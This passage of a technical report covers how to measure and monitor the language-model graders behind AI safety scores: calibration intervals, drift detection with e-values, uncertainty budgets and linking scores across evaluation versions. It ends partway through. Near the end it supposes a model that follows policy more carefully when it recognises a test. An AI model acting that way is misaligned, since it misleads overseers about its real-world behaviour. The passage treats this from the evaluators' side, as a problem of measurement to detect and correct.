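NAAIMES is firmer on comparability and advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for the outputs they compare. But its guide deals mainly with capability tests. It excludes tests of refusal and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't directly cover scores such as not_unsafe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, expects shared practices to make evaluations more comparable. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

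The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates measurement standards worldwide, has also begun work on AI. The terms of reference for its *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI*, approved in February 2025, include guidance on traceability, uncertainty and bias for AI algorithms. The group plans a vocabulary that notes where metrologists and AI researchers use terms differently. It met four times between November 2025 and June 2026, but its page lists no published reference.

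National metrology institutes have mostly argued that their expertise would be useful. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, Duncan of the UK's National Physical Laboratory writes that institutes could apply their experience of traceability to the whole life cycle of an AI system, and that their independence lets them work across competing companies. *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, from the Dutch institute VSL, calls for continuing evaluation beyond one-off calibration.

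Two Chinese government bodies issued a guideline on AI metrology in May 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building*, 2026). It aims to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable" and calls for standard reference datasets (Tang, *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*, 2026). Its planned research centres and pilot projects were still to come when Tang wrote in June.

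NIST has several programmes that readers could mistake for a reference. NIST's *Metrology Center* publishes a catalogue of AI metrics, but listing a metric doesn't mean that NIST has endorsed or validated it. NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon in August, a framework that organisations can adapt to their own AI applications. That flexibility makes it useful for many kinds of system but prevents it from serving as a fixed scale. Another programme, AITE, tests models on blind data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST cautioned against overinterpreting early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. A shared blind test could make models' scores more comparable, but it would not by itself show whether a developer's safety grader is accurate.

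Several institutes could begin to build a reference by labelling the same answers under one guide. Possolo and colleagues consider the consensus value from such a comparison traceable if every participant's result is traceable and the organisers require evidence of this for each result.

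## Calibration intervals: when to recheck a grader

A calibration shows how well an instrument worked on the day of the check. Laboratories therefore set a calibration interval, the time or amount of use allowed before the next check. An evaluation team likewise has to decide how long to rely on a grader's last comparison with human labels before repeating it.

### How laboratories choose an interval

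The main guidance is *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It advises a laboratory to begin by estimating how long an instrument will stay within its maximum permissible error, the largest error the laboratory can accept. Someone who knows such instruments makes the estimate from the manufacturer's advice, the expected use, the surroundings and data on similar devices.

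The laboratory then adjusts the interval to fit the instrument's record. In the simplest method, the "staircase", it lengthens the next interval if the error is within, say, 80% of the limit, and shortens it if the error exceeds the limit. Suppose the laboratory checks a balance every year and allows an error of up to 10 mg. After an error of 6 mg, the next check might come in 18 months, and after an error of 12 mg, in six months.

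ILAC and OIML advise against keeping a fixed interval without ever reviewing it. They also warn against very long intervals, because a laboratory that finds a fault late may have to withdraw many certificates or redo a lot of work.

NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) gives typical starting intervals of 12 months for a balance and 48 months for a one-kilogram reference standard. Cast-iron weights start at six months, until the laboratory has data to show that they are stable. The interval also depends on the item's share of a measurement's uncertainty. If that share is more than a quarter, NIST sets a reliability target of 99%, meaning a 99% chance that the item is still within tolerance when the next check is due. For smaller shares the target is 95%. NIST doesn't accept a shortage of money or staff as a reason to lengthen the interval.

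### Calendar, events and evidence

A team can decide when to recheck a grader in three ways.

| Rule | When the team rechecks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | After a set time, such as three months | A change just after one check goes unnoticed until the next |
| Event | After a new snapshot, prompt, policy text or parser | The team has to know about the change |
| Evidence | When monitoring suggests that the grader has shifted | The team needs regular data and a test that seldom raises false alarms |

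Zhang and Yang propose a compatibility audit when a team replaces its grader. An event-triggered check like this works only if the team can tell which grader it is using. Zhang and Yang identified their open-weight graders by revision hash, a code that changes whenever the files change, but teams that rent a grader usually have only the name the provider gives it.

Laboratories often combine the rules. NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Periodic Recalibration of State Standards* (2019) lets a laboratory recalibrate when evidence points to a change, provided it also states a maximum interval in years, so a plan with only "calibration as needed" is unacceptable.

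The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard* on calibration uses all three rules for clinical laboratories in the United States. A laboratory must verify its calibration at least every six months, after a complete change of reagents or the replacement of a critical part, and when control samples show an unusual shift that it can't otherwise correct. For a grader, the prompt and policy text correspond to the reagents, the model snapshot to the critical part, and the anchor set to the control samples.

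### Hosted graders change in steps

The staircase suits instruments that wear slowly. If a brass weight has lost 1 mg in each of the past three years, the laboratory can predict roughly when it will be 5 mg too light. A language model doesn't wear, and a hosted grader behaves the same way, apart from the usual variation between runs, until its provider changes something. Then it can shift all at once. Ten good checks in a row suggest that the provider seldom makes changes that matter, but it could still make one the next day.

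Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 hosted models from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible token. They flagged a change when these values shifted far more than usual.

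They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per model per year. The rate varied by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. OpenAI's models were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so an open-weight grader guarantees stability only if the team runs it itself.

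At the average rate, a model has a 35% chance of changing at least once in six months. If every change mattered, a team would have to check about every 22 days to meet NIST's 95% target and about every four days to meet the 99% target. These intervals are probably shorter than necessary, because the method can detect a change as small as one training step, which may not alter any verdicts. The changes are also unconfirmed. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, told Chauvin and colleagues that they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

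The same method could tell a team when to run a full check. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year. ILAC and OIML describe a similar arrangement for complex instruments, in which a simple device tests a few critical properties every day and the instrument goes for full calibration only if it fails one of these tests. They caution that the instrument may fail in a way the device doesn't measure. Likewise, a team can't tell from the reply to "x" that a colleague has edited the grading prompt, and could miss a change that affects only later tokens.

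Only 23% of the working models on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only ordinary output. The method searches for prompts whose replies change greatly when the model changes even slightly, then repeats those prompts over time.

### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A team that watches its grader continuously has to decide, after each new result, whether the grader has changed or the difference is chance. A single conventional statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

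Successive tests of a grader usually share much of their data, so the risk still rises, but more slowly than this. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulations of surveys with no real effect. A 5% test, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave a false alarm in about 35% of the simulations. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that the chance of a false alarm can reach 100% if such testing continues without limit.

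*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a solution in terms of betting. A player starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Each bet must make no profit on average if the hypothesis is true, so a player who becomes rich has evidence that it is false. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing has changed, the chance of the player's wealth ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game continues. A player who waits for $20 before concluding that something has changed can therefore check the total after every bet, and the risk of wrongly reaching that conclusion stays at or below 5%.

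### How the "Who Drifted" monitor works

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this idea to companies that use a language-model grader to monitor an AI product. When scores fall, the product may have got worse, which Li calls system drift, or the grader may have become stricter. To tell which happened, the method has the current grader repeatedly rescore a human-labelled anchor set.

Before monitoring starts, the team measures the average gap between the grader's scores and the human ones. Li puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and rescales the gap to the same range:

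g = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the grader and the human agree. Once monitoring begins, the grader rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every five new answers. Each result multiplies a running wealth, which starts at 1, by a factor:

factor = 1 + λ × (g − g₀)

Here g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet. This version tests whether the grader has become more lenient, and a second version with the sign reversed tests whether it has become stricter.

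Suppose g₀ is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and the human score for an anchor is 0.75. If the grader gives 1.0, the gap is 0.625 and the factor is 1.10. If it gives 0.5, the gap is 0.375 and the factor is 0.90. The factor averages one when the grader is unchanged, because high and low scores balance, but a more lenient grader produces factors above one more often, so the wealth tends to grow. The software sets each bet from earlier results only, so a bet can't depend on the score it will be applied to.

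The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold. With five rubrics, or scoring criteria, and two directions for each, it keeps 10 separate wealths. To hold the total risk of a false alarm to 5%, the monitor allots each wealth a risk of 0.5%, so the threshold is 1 / 0.005, or 200.

If the wealth grows by an average of 5% per check, it reaches 200 after ln 200 / ln 1.05 ≈ 109 checks. With one check for every 10 new answers, the alarm comes after about 1,090 answers. Li allowed a 10% risk, which lowers the threshold to 100, and checked an anchor after every five answers. At the same growth rate, that alarm would come after about 475 answers. This estimate is realistic, since the median delay for a real change of grader version in Li's tests was 498.

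Only a change in the grader or its prompt can move the anchor scores. But a stricter grader also lowers the scores of new answers, so it may trigger the product alarm before the anchor scores provide enough evidence to trigger theirs. Li therefore adds a guard window, a set number of further answers that the monitor waits for after a product alarm. If the anchor alarm has gone off by the end of the window, the monitor attributes the drift to the grader. Otherwise, it attributes the drift to the product.

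### Results

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each run used a stream of 1,200 items, with any change made at item 300. The main set-up had 200 anchors and checked one after every five items. "Strict prompt" in the table means the model stayed the same but was told to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two.

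| | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New grader version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the grader, window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the grader, window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms without any drift, Li's method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms without any drift, repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

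Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by at most 0.07. Li's comparison with other detectors reports a 97% detection rate for the assistant answers, apparently because two of the 60 alarms sounded before the change. Detection also depended heavily on the number of checks. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 items, the monitor detected only 4 of 60 changes on each dataset.

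The monitor never attributed the new grader version's effect on scores to the product, but this is weak evidence that it identifies the source of drift correctly. The product alarm responds only to falling scores, and the new grader was more lenient, which tends to raise scores.

The strict prompt is a better test, because it lowered the scores enough to set off product alarms. In half of the 120 runs the product also became worse, and Li still counts "grader" as the correct answer. These runs account for 53 of the 110 correct attributions for assistant answers. The monitor can't attribute drift to both the grader and the product, so a team that relies on its attribution could miss a real decline in the product. After a grader alarm, the team needs to recalibrate the grader and then check the product again.

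The z-test compares recent anchor gaps with the starting average, and Li describes its repeated use as the industry default. Each run contained 240 anchor checks, and every check gave the test another chance to raise a false alarm. Li also tried a classical detector, Page–Hinkley, with an alarm level set on drift-free data. It kept false alarms to 8% on the assistant answers but detected the new grader version in only 8% of runs.

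If having the expensive grader score every item costs 1, the main set-up cost about 0.64. The cheap grader's scores for all the items cost 0.125, the expensive grader's scores for 30% of them cost 0.30, and the anchor checks made up most of the rest (0.20). With the 300-item window, the cost for assistant answers rose to between 0.68 and 0.71. A version that cost 0.21 missed most declines in the product.

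### Limits for safety scores

The streams were simulations that replayed stored scores, so an unchanged grader always gave an anchor exactly the same score. A live grader's scores vary, so a team can only estimate its average starting gap. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the monitor may count the error as drift and eventually raise a false alarm, even if the grader is stable. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces this risk.

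Li's results also don't show how quickly the monitor would react after a long quiet period, because every simulated change came at the same early point. The wealth tends to shrink slowly while the grader stays the same, since a factor of 1.10 followed by one of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.99. If it has fallen to 0.1 by the time the grader changes, it has to grow 2,000-fold to reach 200.

The data concern helpfulness and the quality of summaries, not safety policies. A safety grader usually returns pass or fail, and it can begin to miss more violations while also raising more false alarms. On a balanced anchor set, these errors could cancel out and leave the average gap unchanged. A team can avoid this by keeping separate wealths for violating and acceptable anchors. Tracking two directions for each gives four wealths, so the threshold at a 5% risk would be 80.

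Li pools all topics in the anchor checks, which makes a change limited to one kind of content harder to detect. This is a serious gap for safety graders, which may change in only one category of harm. Monitoring 12 categories separately would raise the threshold from 80 to 960. At 5% growth per check, the alarm would take 141 checks to trigger instead of 90, and each category would receive only a twelfth of the checks.

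### A rule for occasional evaluations

Most safety evaluations have no continuous stream. A developer may run one a few times a year, when it has a new model to test. The grader's condition between those runs doesn't matter, so the team can tie its checks to the evaluations:

1. Record the grader's snapshot, instructions, policy text, parser and settings. After any change, run the full anchor set before the grader scores anything important.
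2. Even if the record shows no change, run the anchor set immediately before each evaluation and again immediately after it.
3. If grading takes several days, mix anchors in with the new answers, so that the team can tell when a change happened.
4. Set a maximum age for the human labels, such as one year, and review them sooner if the policy changes.

Checking the grader less often would save very little, because the human labels are the expensive part and the team already has them. At Li's price of about $0.0016 per grader call, regrading an anchor set of 900 answers costs about $1.40. Even if a more elaborate grader cost 20 times as much, two checks would cost less than $60.

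Checking the grader before and after each run also limits how many scores a failed check puts in doubt. If the grader passes the first check and fails the second, only that run's scores are in doubt, and the team can regrade its stored answers. With checks every six months, a failure could cast doubt on half a year of scores.

The team should decide in advance how large a shift it will accept, just as a laboratory sets a maximum permissible error. For example, if it can tolerate a change of half a percentage point in specificity, the limit on 800 acceptable anchors is a net change of four false alarms. If repeated runs of an unchanged grader differ by that much, the team needs more anchors or several verdicts per anchor before it can apply the limit.

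Even occasional checks can add up to a substantial risk of a false alarm. Four evaluations a year with two checks each make eight checks. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 34%. Lowering the risk for each check to about 0.6% brings the yearly risk back to 5%.

This stricter level makes small changes harder to detect in a single check, but the team can combine checks over time. Chugg and colleagues explain that the betting results from separate batches of data can be multiplied. If three successive anchor checks multiply the wealth by 4, 3 and 2, none reaches the threshold of 20 alone, but their product is 24, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The team has to choose each bet before seeing the batch and include the checks that reduce its wealth.

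A team that knows how many checks it will make can use a somewhat lower threshold than 20. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), the team can stop early, but it may lose the protection against false alarms if it continues past the planned number. A team that makes eight checks a year could commit to a new plan each January, with a separate 5% risk of a false alarm for each year.

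## Uncertainty budgets for a safety score

A safety score is somewhat uncertain even when its grader has just passed its check, because the team estimated the grader's error rates from a limited number of human labels. The choice of prompts, their wording and chance variation between runs add to the uncertainty. An uncertainty budget is a table that lists the size of each source and combines them into one margin of error.

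Such margins are rare in AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers give any statistics.

### From a list of sources to an interval

Metrologists follow JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known by its subtitle, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. Its method has five steps:

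1. Write the measurement model, an equation that connects the result to everything that affects it.
2. List the sources of uncertainty, including corrections whose best estimate is zero.
3. Express each source as a standard uncertainty, which has the same meaning as a standard deviation.
4. Combine them into one figure.
5. Multiply that figure by a coverage factor to get an interval. A factor of 2 gives about 95% coverage if the errors roughly follow a bell curve.

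For the third step, a laboratory can use statistics from repeated observations, such as ten weighings of one object. The Guide calls this a Type A evaluation. A Type B evaluation uses other evidence, such as a certificate or an expert's judgement. Suppose a manufacturer guarantees only that a thermometer is right to within 0.5 °C. If every error in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 0.5 / √3, or 0.29 °C.

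When the sources are independent and each shifts the result by its full amount, they combine as

combined uncertainty = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

Independent errors partly cancel, so uncertainties of 3 and 4 combine to 5, the square root of the sum of their squares. Squaring gives the largest source the most weight, so halving a small one hardly changes the total.

The Guide covers a safety score, which is a rate, but not a single verdict, which is a category. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the Guide to categories by giving each possible category a probability that later calculations can use.

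### A budget for a score of 0.90

Suppose a model passes on 360 of 400 prompts, which gives a score of 0.90. A simple measurement model is

score = observed pass rate + grading noise + grader correction + wording effect + label effect

The last four terms have a best estimate of zero in this example, but each is uncertain.

| Source | Basis for the estimate | Standard uncertainty | Share of combined variance |
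|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sampling | √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) | 0.015 | 26% |
| Repeat grading | Spread when the grader scores the same answers again | 0.006 | 4% |
| Grader calibration | Comparison with human labels on 100 answers | 0.020 | 46% |
| Prompt wording | Spread between rewritten versions of the 400 prompts | 0.010 | 12% |
| Human labels | Largest plausible shift of 0.017 either way, divided by √3 | 0.010 | 12% |
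| Combined | | 0.029 | 100% |

The calibration figure comes from people labelling 100 randomly chosen answers. The grader disagrees with them on four, raising two false alarms and missing two violations. These mistakes cancel, so the correction is zero, but a different sample of 100 answers might have produced four false alarms and no misses. The standard uncertainty of the correction is √(0.04 / 100), or 0.020.

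To estimate the uncertainty from the human labels, the team counts the answers the experts disagree on as violations, then recounts them as acceptable. This moves the score by up to 0.017 in either direction, and the team treats every value in that range as equally likely.

With a coverage factor of 2, the score is 0.90 ± 0.059, or roughly 0.84 to 0.96. A team that counted only prompt sampling would report ±0.030, about half as wide.

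These figures are rough. Four disagreements in 100 could easily have been two or seven, which would put the calibration uncertainty at 0.014 or 0.026. The budget also counts some noise twice, because random flips in individual verdicts already contribute to the spread that the sampling formula describes. Without the repeat-grading row, the combined figure would still round to 0.029.

### What more prompts can't reduce

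The uncertainty from prompt sampling and repeat grading shrinks as the team adds prompts, because chance errors on separate answers average out. The other three sources of uncertainty are systematic, so adding prompts doesn't reduce them.

In this example, using 40,000 prompts instead of 400 lowers the combined uncertainty only from 0.029 to 0.025. If the team keeps its 400 prompts but has people label 400 answers instead of 100, the calibration uncertainty halves and the combined uncertainty falls to 0.024.

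Adding prompts can make a published interval more misleading. With 40,000 prompts, an interval based on sampling alone would be ±0.003. If the grader's errors lower the score by 0.02, that interval would almost certainly exclude the true value.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how often this happens with real graders. It repeats an analysis on 1,000 random splits of the data, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Intervals around the raw scores almost always contained the true value for one combination of grader and model, where the grader's errors happened to cancel, but never did for several others. Three methods that allowed for grader error produced intervals that contained it about 90% of the time for every combination, but these were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.12 in the budget above.

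The additive correction is the simplest choice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, in the same formula that corrected grader A's reading from 6.4% to 5.0%. Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, as that formula does, also enlarges the sampling uncertainty. For grader A the divisor is 0.88, so a sampling uncertainty of 0.015 becomes 0.017. The paper also describes how to distribute the labelling effort to shorten the interval.

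### The difference between two models

Readers usually want to know whether one model is safer than another. If a second model's score has the same uncertainty budget and the errors in the two scores are independent, all ten uncertainties contribute to the uncertainty in the difference between the scores. But an error that raises both scores equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

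| What the two evaluations have in common | Uncertainty of the difference | With coverage factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader calibration, wording and human labels | 0.0228 | 0.046 |
| Wording and human labels only | 0.0364 | 0.073 |
| Nothing | 0.0415 | 0.083 |

A gap of six percentage points would therefore be convincing if one team tested both models with the same calibrated grader, but inconclusive if two developers had each calibrated their own grader.

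The table treats the two sets of prompts as separate samples. If both models answer the same 400 prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, part of the sampling uncertainty cancels as well. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the smallest figure in the table falls from 0.0228 to 0.0172.

Grader errors don't cancel when the grader errs differently on the two models. Suppose both models break the policy on 10% of prompts, but the grader's specificity is 0.98 on one model's plain answers and 0.96 on the other's more literary ones. The second model will look 1.8 points worse, and testing more prompts won't remove that gap. A team that expects differences of about this size should include 0.018 as a separate source of uncertainty, which raises the uncertainty of the difference from 0.023 to 0.029.

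*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader calibration shared between models can be badly wrong. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. It measured grader quality by J, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. The grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

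| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Same correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the comparison worse because it divided a misleading gap by a small J. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample from the same model. It adjusts this share by the difference between the grader's average score on the test answers and on the labelled sample, and gives the adjustment less weight when the grader is poor. Its estimate put the correct model ahead but exaggerated the lead.

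Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, before sharing a calibration between them. This check can warn of a problem, but passing it doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the models were almost tied, yet the raw scores put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

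The biology case is extreme. For a grader with a J of 0.88, dividing by J enlarges an error by only 14%. But even a small difference in specificity matters when the models' scores are close, as they often are in system cards.

### Where the uncertainty lay in a safety test

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures the sources instead of assuming them. An evaluator runs every combination of answers, grader instructions, temperatures and graders, with repeats. A statistical model then splits the variation among these factors and their interactions. In a simplified form, the uncertainty of the average score is

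u² = (answers) / N + (grader) / M + (answer × grader) / (N × M) + (wording × grader) / (V × M) + …

Each name in brackets stands for the variance from that source, N is the number of answers, M the number of graders and V the number of wordings. "Answer × grader" is graders' disagreement about particular answers, beyond differences in how strict they are overall. Terms without N in the denominator don't shrink as more answers are added.

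Messing applied this to AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, using four chatbots' responses to 36 of its public demonstration prompts. After three exclusions, three graders judged 141 answers, and about 94% of the verdicts were "safe". The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the average score.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers within a hazard category | 20.8% |
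| Answer × grader | 16.7% |
| Wording of the grader's instructions × grader | 12.4% |
| Wording of the grader's instructions alone | Under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve the grader make up 73%, and between 68% and 83% if any one grader is left out. Rewording the instructions had little effect on average because it moved the graders' scores in different directions. A team with only one grader can't count on those shifts cancelling out. The study didn't test the effect of rewording the requests to the chatbots, since it used stored answers.

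Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full experiment, with five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. According to Messing's projections, a fixed budget is better spent on more graders and fewer answers.

Three graders are a small sample for estimating how much graders vary in general. In a supplementary test on 24 answers, Messing compared three groups of three graders. Answer × grader disagreement made up 60.6% of the variance among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 23.8% in the original group and 28.3% among open-weight models. More capable graders therefore don't necessarily agree more about which answers are safe.

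Averaging over graders also brings the score closer to the panel's average, which may be wrong. The grader share in Messing's table and the calibration row in the worked budget describe the same problem in different ways. A team without human labels can use the spread among plausible graders as a rough substitute for a calibration uncertainty, but that spread won't include any error the graders share. If the team has good labels, it can correct for its grader's strictness and needs to include only the uncertainty of the correction.

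### What a small pilot can do

A pilot, a small version of the full experiment, shows where to spend money. Messing tested one on a different task, in which graders judged the political leaning of answers. The pilot used 30 answers, cost $16 and took 4,050 grader calls for each scoring method. The full run used 150 answers, cost $75 and took 54,000 calls.

The pilot ranked the main sources of variance correctly for both scoring methods. When graders chose between two answers, its projection of the full design's variance was within 5.8% of the actual figure. When they rated answers from 1 to 5, the projection was 25.5% too low, which would make a margin of error about 14% too narrow. This test favours the pilot because its data came from the full run.

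A safety team would need to adapt the design. Messing's quick-start guide suggests about 450 calls with a single grader, but that would miss the grader-related sources of variance, which made up 73% of the total in the AILuminate data. If 94% of answers are safe, a random sample of 30 will also contain only about two unsafe ones. The team should use several graders, deliberately add borderline answers, and weight those answers down in the analysis to match their share of the real test.

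### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Some published intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, has intervals of this kind, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing reanalysed the benchmark and also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Part of the harness effect differed from model to model, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so testing two models in the same harness wouldn't cancel that part.

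An interval based only on reruns can still be appropriate for a narrower question. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the set could have included.

Suppose the 400 safety prompts vary in difficulty, and a model's responses to the same prompt also vary from run to run. The total variance of a verdict is 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09. Say that 0.06 comes from differences between prompts and 0.03 from variation between runs on the same prompt.

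| Runs per prompt | Uncertainty for these 400 prompts | Uncertainty for all similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0087 | 0.0150 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0125 |

Two models that score 0.90 and 0.92 over ten runs would differ clearly on this set, but there would be only weak evidence that they differ on similar prompts. A developer that says its model rarely gives dangerous advice is making a claim about future requests, so it needs the wider interval. Even that interval assumes that the prompts resemble a random sample of those requests. If the developer chose them because earlier models had failed on them, the result applies only to similarly difficult prompts.

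Keller and colleagues analysed 22 AI systems on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models. This method estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together, treating the difficulties as random draws from a population. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. However, it requires more assumptions about the data, which may fit a safety test poorly if a system always passes most prompts and often fails a few.

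The method also reveals differences between tasks with similar average scores. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. On logical fallacies, the pattern was reversed. For a safety score, the first pattern would suggest looking for the particular requests that cause failures, and the second would suggest that users might get a bad answer by asking again.

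The three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning with questions that have known answers, so the analysis covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions and the variation between runs. A safety team would have to add the uncertainty from grader calibration and human labels.

### What a budget can't hold

A budget includes only the sources of uncertainty that its makers know about. If a provider replaces the grader after calibration, the calibration row still describes the old one. In the small comparison of safety graders on attack conversations, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised the score by 7.4 points, more than the total uncertainty of ±5.9 points in the worked example. The team can't set a sensible allowance for a change of unknown size, so it has to rely on anchor checks to detect one.

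An uncertainty budget also cannot correct a poor choice of what to measure. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech and so produces precise but incomplete estimates. More prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval but still leave out coded hate speech. Similarly, ±0.059 around a score from single chat messages does not show how much the score could differ in long conversations or for an agent that can run commands.

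It is harder to account for a model that behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model follows the policy more carefully when it recognises a test prompt, so that it passes 90% of the time in the test but 80% in ordinary use. The 80% figure lies outside the interval of 0.84 to 0.96, even though every row of the budget may be correct. Repeat runs, reworded prompts and more human labels would not reveal the gap, because they all describe the model's behaviour under test conditions.

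Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use by comparing its test results with graded samples from real use, or with its results on prompts it is less likely to recognise as a test. If they can estimate the size of the difference, they can correct the score and add the correction's uncertainty to the budget. Otherwise, the uncertainty interval applies only to the model's behaviour in the test.

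## Carrying old scores over to a new evaluation version

An uncertainty budget describes a score from one evaluation version. When a team moves to a new version, it also needs to know where the old scores would fall on the new scale. Relating the two scales is called linking. The best method depends on which part of the evaluation changed and on what the team kept from the old version.

| Method | Changes it can bridge | Main assumption | Main cost |
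|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun old models | Any | The old snapshot is still available | A full evaluation of each model |
| Regrade stored answers | Grader, policy text, parser or scoring rule | The prompts are the same, and the team kept the answers | Grader calls |
| Correct both rates for grader error | Grader | The team knows each grader's error rates on the answers it graded | Human labels |
| Fit a map between the scales | Any | Other models follow the same map | Several models scored on both versions |
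| Use shared prompts to build a common scale | Prompts | The shared prompts stay equally hard, and the grader stays the same | Many reference models |

### Rerunning models and regrading answers

Rerunning an old model needs the fewest assumptions, because the team measures the new score directly. But it can be slow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, says on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks. Rerunning is also impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

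Regrading is much cheaper. Suppose a team's old model scored 0.92 with the old grader, and its new model scores 0.90 with a new grader on the same prompts. Safety seems to have fallen by two points. The team then runs the new grader on the old model's stored answers and gets 0.88. The apparent change splits into two parts:

apparent change = change in model + change in grader

0.90 − 0.92 = (0.90 − 0.88) + (0.88 − 0.92)

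−0.02 = +0.02 − 0.04

The new grader is four points stricter on the old answers. Under that grader, the new model is two points better than the old one.

With 1,000 prompts, the two-point rise could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 1.4 points if the two models' results are independent, and about 1.0 if they correlate at 0.5. The grader's effect is much clearer because both graders judged the same answers. If 50 verdicts changed from pass to fail and 10 changed the other way, the four-point drop has a standard error of 0.8 points.

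If the old grader is still available, the team should also run it on the new answers. A score of 0.94 would mean a two-point improvement under both graders. A score of 0.91 would mean a one-point decline under the old grader, so the two graders would rank the models' safety differently. The team would then need human labels to determine which model is safer.

Regrading 10,000 answers costs $16 at the price per call in Li's drift study. But it is possible only if the team kept every answer and, for agents, the full record of their actions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation requires data on individual test items. Regrading is a practical example, because it can't be done from a published average.

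### Correcting for grader error

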